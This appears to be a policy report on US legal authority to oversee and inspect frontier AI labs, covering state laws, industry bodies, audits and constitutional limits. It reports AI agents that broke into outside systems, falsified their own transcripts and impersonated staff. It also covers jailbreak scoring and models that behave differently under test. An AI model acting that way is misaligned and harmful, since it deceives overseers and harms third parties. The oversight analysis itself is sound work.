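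In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and list the kinds of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. Those officials can ask for the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds that SB 53 allows.

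The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials obtain them. Legislators evidently thought officials might do so, perhaps in an investigation, but did not give them a right to the documents.

### What officials can demand under each law

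California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand records after receiving a report, and none of the three laws lets officials enter a lab. The table lists the powers each law grants.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with the information the office requires | Every year, with the information the agency requires |
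| Underlying records | No right to demand them | No right to demand them | No right for officials; an auditor sees those reasonably necessary from 2028 |
| Unredacted documents | Developer keeps them for five years | Developer keeps them for five years | Same, but the auditor may read them |
| Questions to the company | No provision | A named contact must receive them | A named contact must receive them |
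| Entry to premises | None | None | None for officials; the developer may require the auditor to work there |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three states therefore has a standing right to inspect a frontier lab. Illinois does require an annual audit, which gives a private auditor a legal right to the company's records whether or not anyone suspects a violation. But state officials have no right to inspect the lab themselves or to read everything the auditor writes.

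Officials in New York and Illinois could try to use the registration clauses to ask about unreleased models or recent failures of control. New York's disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Illinois uses almost the same words. The company would write the answers, however, and it could object that the clause covers only the kind of information the act goes on to list, such as owners and addresses. New York's rulemaking power might help its office defend such questions, but it would be a much weaker basis for a rule letting officials enter a data centre, since the act mentions nothing of the kind. The Department of Financial Services examines banks, but the RAISE Act does not extend those powers to AI developers.

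All three laws leave existing legal powers intact, so the attorneys general can still issue subpoenas under consumer protection and other laws. An incident report gives them a better idea of what to ask for.

### An incident in January 2027

Suppose a lab covered by all three laws is testing an agent in-house. The agent gets onto the internet and disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring two patients. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, the lab's engineers confirm that their agent was responsible. The event counts as a critical safety incident in all three states because the lab's loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury.

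1. **By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 12 January**, if the agent still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority. This could be the police or a public safety agency, and it need not be any of the state offices that normally receive reports.
2. **By 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January**, the lab must report to New York's new office and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
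3. **By Tuesday 26 January**, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

If the engineers already had strong evidence on the previous Friday, the 72 hours in New York and Illinois would have started then, even if their managers wanted to wait for certainty.

California's office must review the report and can pass it on, but it can't use SB 53 to demand the agent's logs. The lab's next summary of internal risks, which the lab also writes, might contain more detail. Bonta could issue a subpoena under his other powers, or sue if he had grounds to think that the lab had broken its published framework or misled the public about its safeguards.

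New York's office can put questions to the contact the lab has named to receive them. The act sets no deadline for answering and no specific penalty for refusing. The office can also send the report to the state's attorney general, who has subpoena powers under other laws.

In Illinois, the attorney general receives the report directly. The state could act if the lab reported late or misled people about catastrophic risk. But the state's framework and audit requirements for labs don't begin until 2028, so the attorney general could not yet penalise the lab for breaking a promise in its framework, and no auditor would have to check whether the lab had kept its promises.

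If the same agent stole the hospital's files and nobody was hurt, the lab would probably have nothing to report under any of the three laws, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hospital would probably have to report the theft under health privacy law, but it might not know that an AI model was responsible. California's November recommendations are meant to close this gap by requiring developers to report more kinds of incident.

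### Federal efforts to override state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws this way, but he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, asked the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as The National Law Review notes.

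By July 2026 the Justice Department had moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic decision-making, according to National Law Review. That law covers how automated systems treat people in areas such as hiring and lending. A federal victory in that case would not automatically affect the frontier laws, which deal with catastrophic risk and mostly require companies to publish and report information.

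Trump's order said state laws could be challenged for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce or for conflicting with existing federal rules. Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so a California requirement can change how a company behaves across the country. The states can reply that many ordinary laws also have effects outside the state that passed them. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state even though they mainly affected farms elsewhere. The conflict argument is also hard to make while Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers.

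Free speech may be the stronger ground for challenging the laws, since they make companies publish statements about contested risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Requiring confidential incident reports would probably be easier to defend than requiring published frameworks, because the reports give officials facts about particular events.

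The political argument is mostly about whether rules should be uniform across states. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the bill but feared it would encourage more states to take the lead instead of Congress. Anthropic supported the bill, though its co-founder Jack Clark said federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

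At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that differing state laws worry companies (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may define AI products differently, and some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it. He expects small businesses to suffer most and some services to withdraw from difficult states. Keith also reports the opposing case from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who said that states had acted because Congress had not, and that Congress could build on approaches the states tested. Fiefia opposes a three-year ban on state rules in one federal bill because "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he accepts a federal role on catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

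Schruers' objection is weaker against the three frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. The three laws share their main definitions, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and says they have created a national standard in practice. A developer must still track different deadlines and send reports to several offices, but this is a minor nuisance for a company of that size. The differences would grow if California adopted its November recommendations and other states did not.

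The laws also offer a way to reduce duplication without overriding the states. Each lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least roughly as strict. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits. In California and New York, the standard can be a guidance document instead of a law, so officials there could recognise the voluntary incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October, if they judged them strict enough. A company that chose to follow those practices instead of the state's rules would then violate state law if it broke them.

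## Industry bodies and private auditors

State laws leave frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks, and the developers have worked out some of the standards together. Six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that publishes guidance and passes warnings between its members but has no power to inspect or punish them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Labs can also hire private auditors, but how much an audit can prove depends on the auditor's access.

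### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. It had the same six members in June 2026, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which signed the White House accord, was not a member.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety and intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The Forum took in $3 million in its 2025 financial year, about a fifth of CAISI's budget this year. The Forum's *Our mission* says that the organisation is funded by members' fees, does not lobby, and answers to a board of members' representatives. At least four of the six board members named in the annual report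 worked in policy or public affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to warn one another about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; attempts to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Sharing is voluntary and confidential. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and that the Forum planned to try the same with other frontier companies. The full agreement isn't public, as an online commenter notes in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

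When OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs of trouble with its agents in late May 2026, the company could have used this channel to warn its competitors. The Forum's public description of the agreement doesn't suggest that OpenAI had to warn them, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Government officials have even less right to the information. In a brief published that month, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) said that a developer may choose to tell an agency about a new capability or an early test result, and that the exchange can be informal, with both sides agreeing on its terms. The Forum treats incident reporting to an authority separately.

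The Frontier Model Forum also publishes technical guidance. Its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by 10 September 2026, on subjects such as when a model's biological knowledge becomes dangerous and how third parties should assess a lab. A brief on security practices for AI agents came out on 3 June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The list includes no assessment of whether members follow the guidance.

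A fund that the Forum now manages has also paid for useful research. SecureBio, which now evaluates part of Anthropic's risk report, used a grant from the fund to build a 322-question test of whether models can help solve practical problems in virus research.

### What the Forum did after the summer

None of the publications listed by 10 September mentioned the July breach in its title. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said that the AI community did "not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment" and that it was developing its own framework. Setting common standards is one of the main purposes of the Forum, which had been operating for three years.

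The Forum has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what other models and tools already allow
- how many different kinds of attack it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first score limits the overall rating. For example, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little, because criminals already sell that service. The first version covers cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

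Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. They had no such scale in June, when Commerce shut down Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that several weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, that jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain. Officials might have disputed the comparison, but both sides would have known which comparison mattered. The scale does not help with the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had jailbroken those agents.

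If a member ignored all the Forum's guidance, the Forum could presumably expel it. The company would stop receiving shared warnings but could keep training and selling models.

### What gives FINRA its force

FINRA is also a private nonprofit funded by the industry, but federal law gives it far more power. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Its examiners visit each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky the firm seems. FINRA can demand records and testimony and copy a firm's books, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. It can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

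A private body therefore holds a standing right to inspect stockbrokers, which is the power that no American authority has over AI labs.

Mark Thomas proposed a similar regulator for AI in Lawfare in April 2026. Google took up the idea in June under the name "FARO", and Hassabis published his own version on 14 July. He wanted testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body*, 2026). The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. It would also write the testing methods and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*).

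Hassabis explained in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Three days after his essay appeared, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

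| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all stockbrokers | Voluntary at first | Voluntary |
| What it can examine | Records, premises and staff | Models, up to 30 days before release | Whatever members choose to share |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of the right to do business | None while participation is voluntary | None |
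| Federal supervision | SEC | Yes; by the SEC in the White House plan | None |
| Who pays | The industry | The leading labs | Member companies |

The proposal would copy FINRA's funding model and federal supervision but, at least at first, not its compulsory membership, which FINRA's other powers depend on. It also focuses on testing models before release, so, like CAISI's agreements, it could miss models that labs use only internally.

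Like the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversee self-regulators, for futures brokers and the power grid respectively. Fortune (2026) is therefore not quite right to explain the choice of the SEC by saying that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to do this. Congress passed one law for futures brokers and another for the power grid, and it would probably have to pass one for AI before anyone could make labs join a self-regulator. Hassabis hoped to have his body running by the end of 2026, but the administration had announced nothing of the kind by early December.

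### Would the labs write their own rules?

Supporters point out that the heads of the leading labs already agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted this. Officials, who had twice improvised restrictions that summer, admitted privately that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. A standing body with published tests would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a better idea of what they had to prove. It could also pay engineers more than the civil service does and change its tests faster than Congress changes laws.

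The obvious objection is that companies would help write, and pay for, the rules that bind them. FINRA is partly protected from industry control because its board must have more public members than industry members and the SEC can reject its rules. It also has about 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. An AI regulator might have fewer than ten, and one of the largest could threaten to leave a voluntary scheme and take much of the budget with it.

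FINRA's history also shows that a regulator with strong powers can miss wrongdoing outside its jurisdiction. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Its examiners regularly visited his brokerage but did not uncover the fraud, which he ran through an advisory business they did not supervise. An AI regulator could similarly miss problems with a lab's internal models if its authority covered only released ones.

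Smaller companies have a different worry, that such plans favour large labs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes much the same charge against Amodei's plans as David Sacks does. The concern also applies to Hassabis's body, which, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, since a court could see this as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that the existing exemption for joint research protects them only partially, and suggests involving the government and possibly changing the law.

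Federal supervision might help with both problems. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. A voluntary AI body with no such statute could not count on the same exemption.

### What an audit can establish

Private auditors do not need a new regulator to start work, and Illinois will require large developers to hire them from 2028. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors need more access to the company's records, models and staff, and can take less on trust.

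| Level | What the auditor can support | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly conclusions about one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Some non-public information | The best of current practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Conclusions about risk across the company, with less reliance on its statements | More non-public records and a wider view of the organisation | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
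| 3 | Firmer conclusions about the whole company, with few assumptions left unchecked | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs and tests on sample chips | Not yet feasible |

The paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it never reaches customers. It also proposes that findings expire when the facts behind them change. For example, a company might update a model a few days after an auditor approves its safeguards.

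Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents. ITPro reports that Anthropic discovered a fourth only while collecting transcripts to show METR, when it noticed a set that the search had missed.

### One claim, three kinds of access

Suppose a lab claims that its safeguards stop at least 99% of requests for help with a serious cyberattack.

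An auditor who sees only documents can read the lab's test report, which might show that 14 of 2,000 requests got through, a failure rate of 0.7%. The auditor can check the arithmetic, ask whether the requests look realistic and see how the lab decided what counted as a failure. But the auditor can't tell whether the lab ran the test five times and reported only the best result.

If the auditor can also query the model, it can write 300 requests of its own. If none gets through, the claim looks good, because with a true failure rate of 1% the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If 12 get through, the failure rate on these requests is 4%, which is evidence against the claim. Either result applies only to the kinds of request the auditor thought of and the version of the model the lab supplied. The claim may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker with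 a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The auditor could use the logs to check whether the lab had left out worse results and how often real users got past the safeguards. The logs could also show that some employees or customers were using the model with the safeguards off, in which case the 99% figure would not apply to them. With the weights, the auditor could remove the safeguards and measure how much the model can help with hacking. If it can't help much, a few safeguard failures hardly matter. The auditor could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

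Even this auditor could not promise that nobody will find a new jailbreak. It would also have to worry about false records, since OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own transcripts. Queries and documents would probably support a level 1 audit, and adding logs and weights would move the audit towards level 2. Only a level 4 audit could rule out the possibility that the company had doctored its logs.

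### Too few auditors, and clients who pay them

Demand for auditors may soon exceed supply. The six companies that signed the White House accord each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and few organisations have the necessary skills. Brundage and his co-authors want the field to grow quickly without lowering its standards, which will be difficult. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already evaluate labs and could gain influence or work if audits became routine. This is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but few other people know as much about what auditors need.

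Experienced evaluators also make serious mistakes, and an auditor with powerful models and weak safeguards can endanger the public. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, accidentally gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models internet access, and the Anthropic models got into the systems of three organisations. In October, during an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

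Financial auditing shows the risk of letting clients pay their auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Brundage and colleagues propose making auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between a lab and an audit firm. They also propose standardising contracts so that labs can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

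Auditors also have no common standard. Two auditors could examine the same lab, one against the lab's own framework and the other against stricter criteria, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The paper recommends an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other scandals. The new body would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

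The accounting board can bar a bad firm from auditing listed companies because the law requires those companies to use auditors registered with the board. An AI lab could still hire an auditor that had lost its accreditation, unless a law or a customer stopped it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that government buyers insist on proper audits, especially for AI used in health and defence. They also want governments to require the labs they buy from to carry insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask what the auditors had seen.

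## Why no American body can inspect an AI lab at will

Private auditors get into a lab because the lab hires them. Government inspectors need legal authority, and in early December 2026 no American official had enough of it to walk into a frontier lab and read its logs whenever they chose. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it.
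2. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects business premises and papers, so officials who want to enter need the owner's consent, a warrant or a valid inspection statute.
3. No statute provides for such inspections of AI developers.

Courts settled the points about agencies and the Fourth Amendment long ago. The claim that no statute authorizes such inspections is harder to defend, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property".

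### Agencies need a statute

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power. A president can't supply the missing power by executive order. In 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the court ruled the seizure unlawful because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it. An executive order sending inspectors into AI labs would face the same objection unless it relied on an existing law.

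This is why CAISI, which has no statute of its own, can test only what companies offer it. Agencies with broader powers can try to stretch older laws to cover AI, but courts have become less willing to let them. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming a new power of great economic and political importance has needed clear permission from Congress. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes.

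Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the government's growing reliance on laws written for other purposes. Each improvised use solves an immediate problem but leaves Congress with more to sort out later. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider regulation by presidential pressure less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute.

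State agencies also need a statute to inspect a lab at will. Before Illinois's audit law was signed, the law firm Akerman observed that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a developer was following its own safety framework.

### Papers and buildings

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. The court has given officials more freedom to demand documents than to enter buildings.

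The Supreme Court at first took a strict view of government demands for company papers. In *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924), the FTC wanted all the letters and telegrams that two tobacco companies had exchanged with their wholesale customers during 1921, and claimed an unlimited right to search them for possible violations. The court refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress could hardly have meant to allow "fishing expeditions into private papers", and that the FTC had to show some reason to think the documents contained evidence.

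*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) was much more favourable to the government. The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, then demanded reports showing that they had obeyed. The producers objected that the FTC was fishing for evidence again. The court upheld the demand and said that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that companies are obeying the law, provided that it has authority to ask, its request is reasonably definite, and the information is relevant. A law requiring labs to hand over their logs on request would therefore probably survive a constitutional challenge, even if officials suspected no violation.

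The cases about buildings start with *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), in which the Supreme Court held that inspectors need a warrant to enter the parts of a business that are closed to the public if the owner refuses to let them in. Norman See had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a routine round of the city's businesses. The inspector had no warrant and no reason to suspect him. A court convicted See, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

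In a companion case, *Camara v. Municipal Court*, the court made these warrants much easier to get than criminal ones. A judge can approve a routine inspection if it follows reasonable standards, based on factors such as the building's age or the time since the last visit. The inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation at that address.

*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the same approach to a federal inspection law. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained, and the inspector said no one had, but the business had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow turned him away, although the statute expressly allowed inspectors to enter workplaces. The court ruled that OSHA needed a warrant but could get one by showing that it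 had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

If a Commerce Department official visited a frontier lab and asked to read the past month's agent logs, the lab could refuse. Under an inspection law like OSHA's, the official could then get a warrant by showing a judge that the lab was next on the inspection schedule. Congress has not passed such a law for AI labs, so the judge would have no inspection programme to enforce. The official would have to persuade the lab or find another legal power that covered the request.

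### Could AI become a closely regulated industry?

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard under a state law that let them inspect vehicle dismantlers. Burger had no licence and no record of the cars on his lot, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the government regulated such businesses so closely that their owners could expect little privacy.

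The court set conditions even for these industries. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and surprise visits must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners that inspectors may come and by limiting when they come, where they go and what they examine.

Los Angeles tried to use this exception for hotels. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the city required hotels to let police read guest registers on demand, and a hotelier who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It held that hotels were not closely regulated, so their owners had to have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they could be penalized for refusing.

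According to the Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, the Supreme Court has applied the exception only to a few industries, such as liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. The institute, which campaigns against these searches, complains that lower courts have gone much further. *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) supports the complaint, since the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated massage businesses as closely regulated. The court asked whether regulation was so pervasive and regular that an owner must expect periodic inspections, in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi.

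The boundaries are still uncertain. Kansas required a kennel owner to make his premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, and the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent his case back to a lower court to decide whether his business was closely regulated. In Maine, lobstermen objected to a rule requiring GPS trackers on their boats. In a brief supporting them, *Thompson v. Wilson*, Milito, Smith and colleagues (2026) urged the Supreme Court to consider whether round-the-clock tracking is an unreasonable search. The question would matter for AI labs too if a law required them to send officials a continuous feed of their logs.

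The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists the factors that the appeals court considered relevant in the Kansas case. Applying them to frontier AI gives a mixed result.

| Factor | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A history of inspections without warrants | None |
| An extensive set of regulations | Only a few state laws, mostly on publishing and reporting |
| Similar rules in other jurisdictions | No inspection power in any American state; some in Europe |
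| A threat to the public | Strong, since developers themselves warn of catastrophic risks |

AI labs would probably fall outside the exception today. The danger they pose is a good argument for including them, especially since the court said in *Patel* that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. But danger is unlikely to be enough without regulations from which labs would know to expect inspectors.

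Congress could write those regulations, and the exception could apply even though the industry is new. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which allowed mine inspections without warrants, the court rejected the idea that the exception covers only industries with a long history of regulation. It pointed out that under such a test, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry like nuclear power without a warrant.

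Congress wouldn't need the exception. It could pass a law like OSHA's and let inspectors get warrants under a neutral schedule. Inspectors could apply without warning the lab, so inspections could still be unannounced. In *Barlow's*, the court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without insisting on a warrant. The Fourth Amendment would affect how Congress designed an inspection programme, but it does not explain why there isn't one.

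### The FTC's right of access

Section 9 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is worded much like a standing right to inspect. It lets the FTC examine and copy a company's documentary evidence "at all reasonable times." In principle, FTC staff could use it to read logs at a lab's offices, without waiting for the company to choose what to send.

However, the right applies only to companies the FTC is investigating or suing. The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since at least September, so both qualify for now, but access is still tied to a particular inquiry. *American Tobacco* concerned this section, and Holmes read it as covering documents that are evidence, not everything in a company's files. The section also contains no provision for running a model or inspecting a data centre.

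In 1980 Congress further limited the FTC's section 9 power by requiring the agency to use civil investigative demands when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. These are the practices most relevant to AI safety, so FTC lawyers would have trouble relying on section 9 for direct access when investigating them. They could still use it in a competition inquiry, perhaps into whether labs had agreed to restrict output, but such an inquiry would give them little justification for reading the transcripts of a hacking test.

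### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The best counterexample is Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep factories supplying the military. It lets the president obtain information, require companies to keep records and take sworn testimony. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* also lets him inspect the "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" of any person if he considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the act.

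The president doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. He also doesn't need to declare an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues point out. The inspection would have to serve the act's purpose of supporting national defence, but Congress has defined that term broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The section also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

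So a president could arguably order a study of security at frontier labs and send Commerce officials to examine logs, question engineers and visit data centres. This would go well beyond the reports that the Biden administration demanded under the same section. Commerce already has inspection rules under another part of the act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a supplier's other customers. Those rules allow written authorisations to interview employees and inspect records and property.

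None of this has become routine inspection, for several reasons. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries. Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024 that its last such assessment of the AI sector dated from 1994. In November 2026 the Pentagon and Commerce announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, which Newsroom America lists under the Defense Production Act. Officials can learn a lot about an industry from a survey like this, but they rely on the answers companies give.

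Before using the section, officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no government body already has adequate data. Congress attached a similar condition to a nearly identical power in a separate law on the defence industry, U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*. Under these requirements, an official couldn't visit a lab just to check on it. A long study with a broad purpose might justify repeated visits, but a lab could challenge the study as a pretext for regulating safety.

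If a lab refused an inspection, *Barlow's* would be a serious problem for the government, because the court required a warrant in that case even though OSHA's statute also allowed inspectors to enter. Refusing to comply with section 705 can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but a company would have a good argument that the government could not punish it for insisting on its constitutional rights.

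Politicians have long been uneasy about using the section in peacetime. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he said that collecting industrial data this way would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans who own and work" in business. Critics of Biden's reporting duty argued that the act was about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, since safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. They cited a 2018 Commerce study of the supply chain for a military transport aircraft, which devoted more than ten pages to spending on physical and cyber security. But they considered it unusual to demand reports indefinitely, because earlier surveys had each covered a single point in time; permanent inspection would be even more unusual.

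The act is also close to expiring. A stopgap law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved its end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The act was therefore still in force in early December, with days to go. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend the act by five years and amend it. Congress could also pass another short extension, perhaps as part of a wider funding deal. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast a year-end package, a stopgap lasting into early 2027 or a mix of the two.

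Congress usually renews the act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, but also a lapse in October and November 2025. Section 705 says that the president's powers last for two years after the act expires. But 705 isn't among the sections that the act's expiry clause exempts, so a lab could argue that the power had ended with the rest. An agency would struggle to hire and train permanent inspectors with such uncertain authority.

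Section 705 therefore lets the president make defined inquiries, which may include a visit. This is less than a standing right to inspect, but it is more than any other federal law provides, and it doesn't depend on finding consumer harm. Nobody can be sure how far it applies to AI labs until an administration tries to use it on one and the lab resists.

### Export checks and government contracts

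Export law also gives Commerce some inspection powers. Its officials can examine the records of companies subject to export controls, check a buyer before granting a licence, and visit the buyer afterwards to see whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. In practice, these checks mostly concern foreign buyers of American products such as advanced chips.

If a lab needed a licence to share its weights or offer its models abroad, Commerce could demand information about the lab's security and might make visits a condition of the licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule. The licence requirement it imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 lasted only 18 days.

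Commerce could impose another by letter. HSF Kramer sees this as part of a wider pattern in which the government increasingly oversees AI through existing powers and informal coordination. But Commerce would still have to connect its inspection to an export. A lab that keeps an experimental model on its own servers for its American staff exports nothing, and officials know least about internal models.

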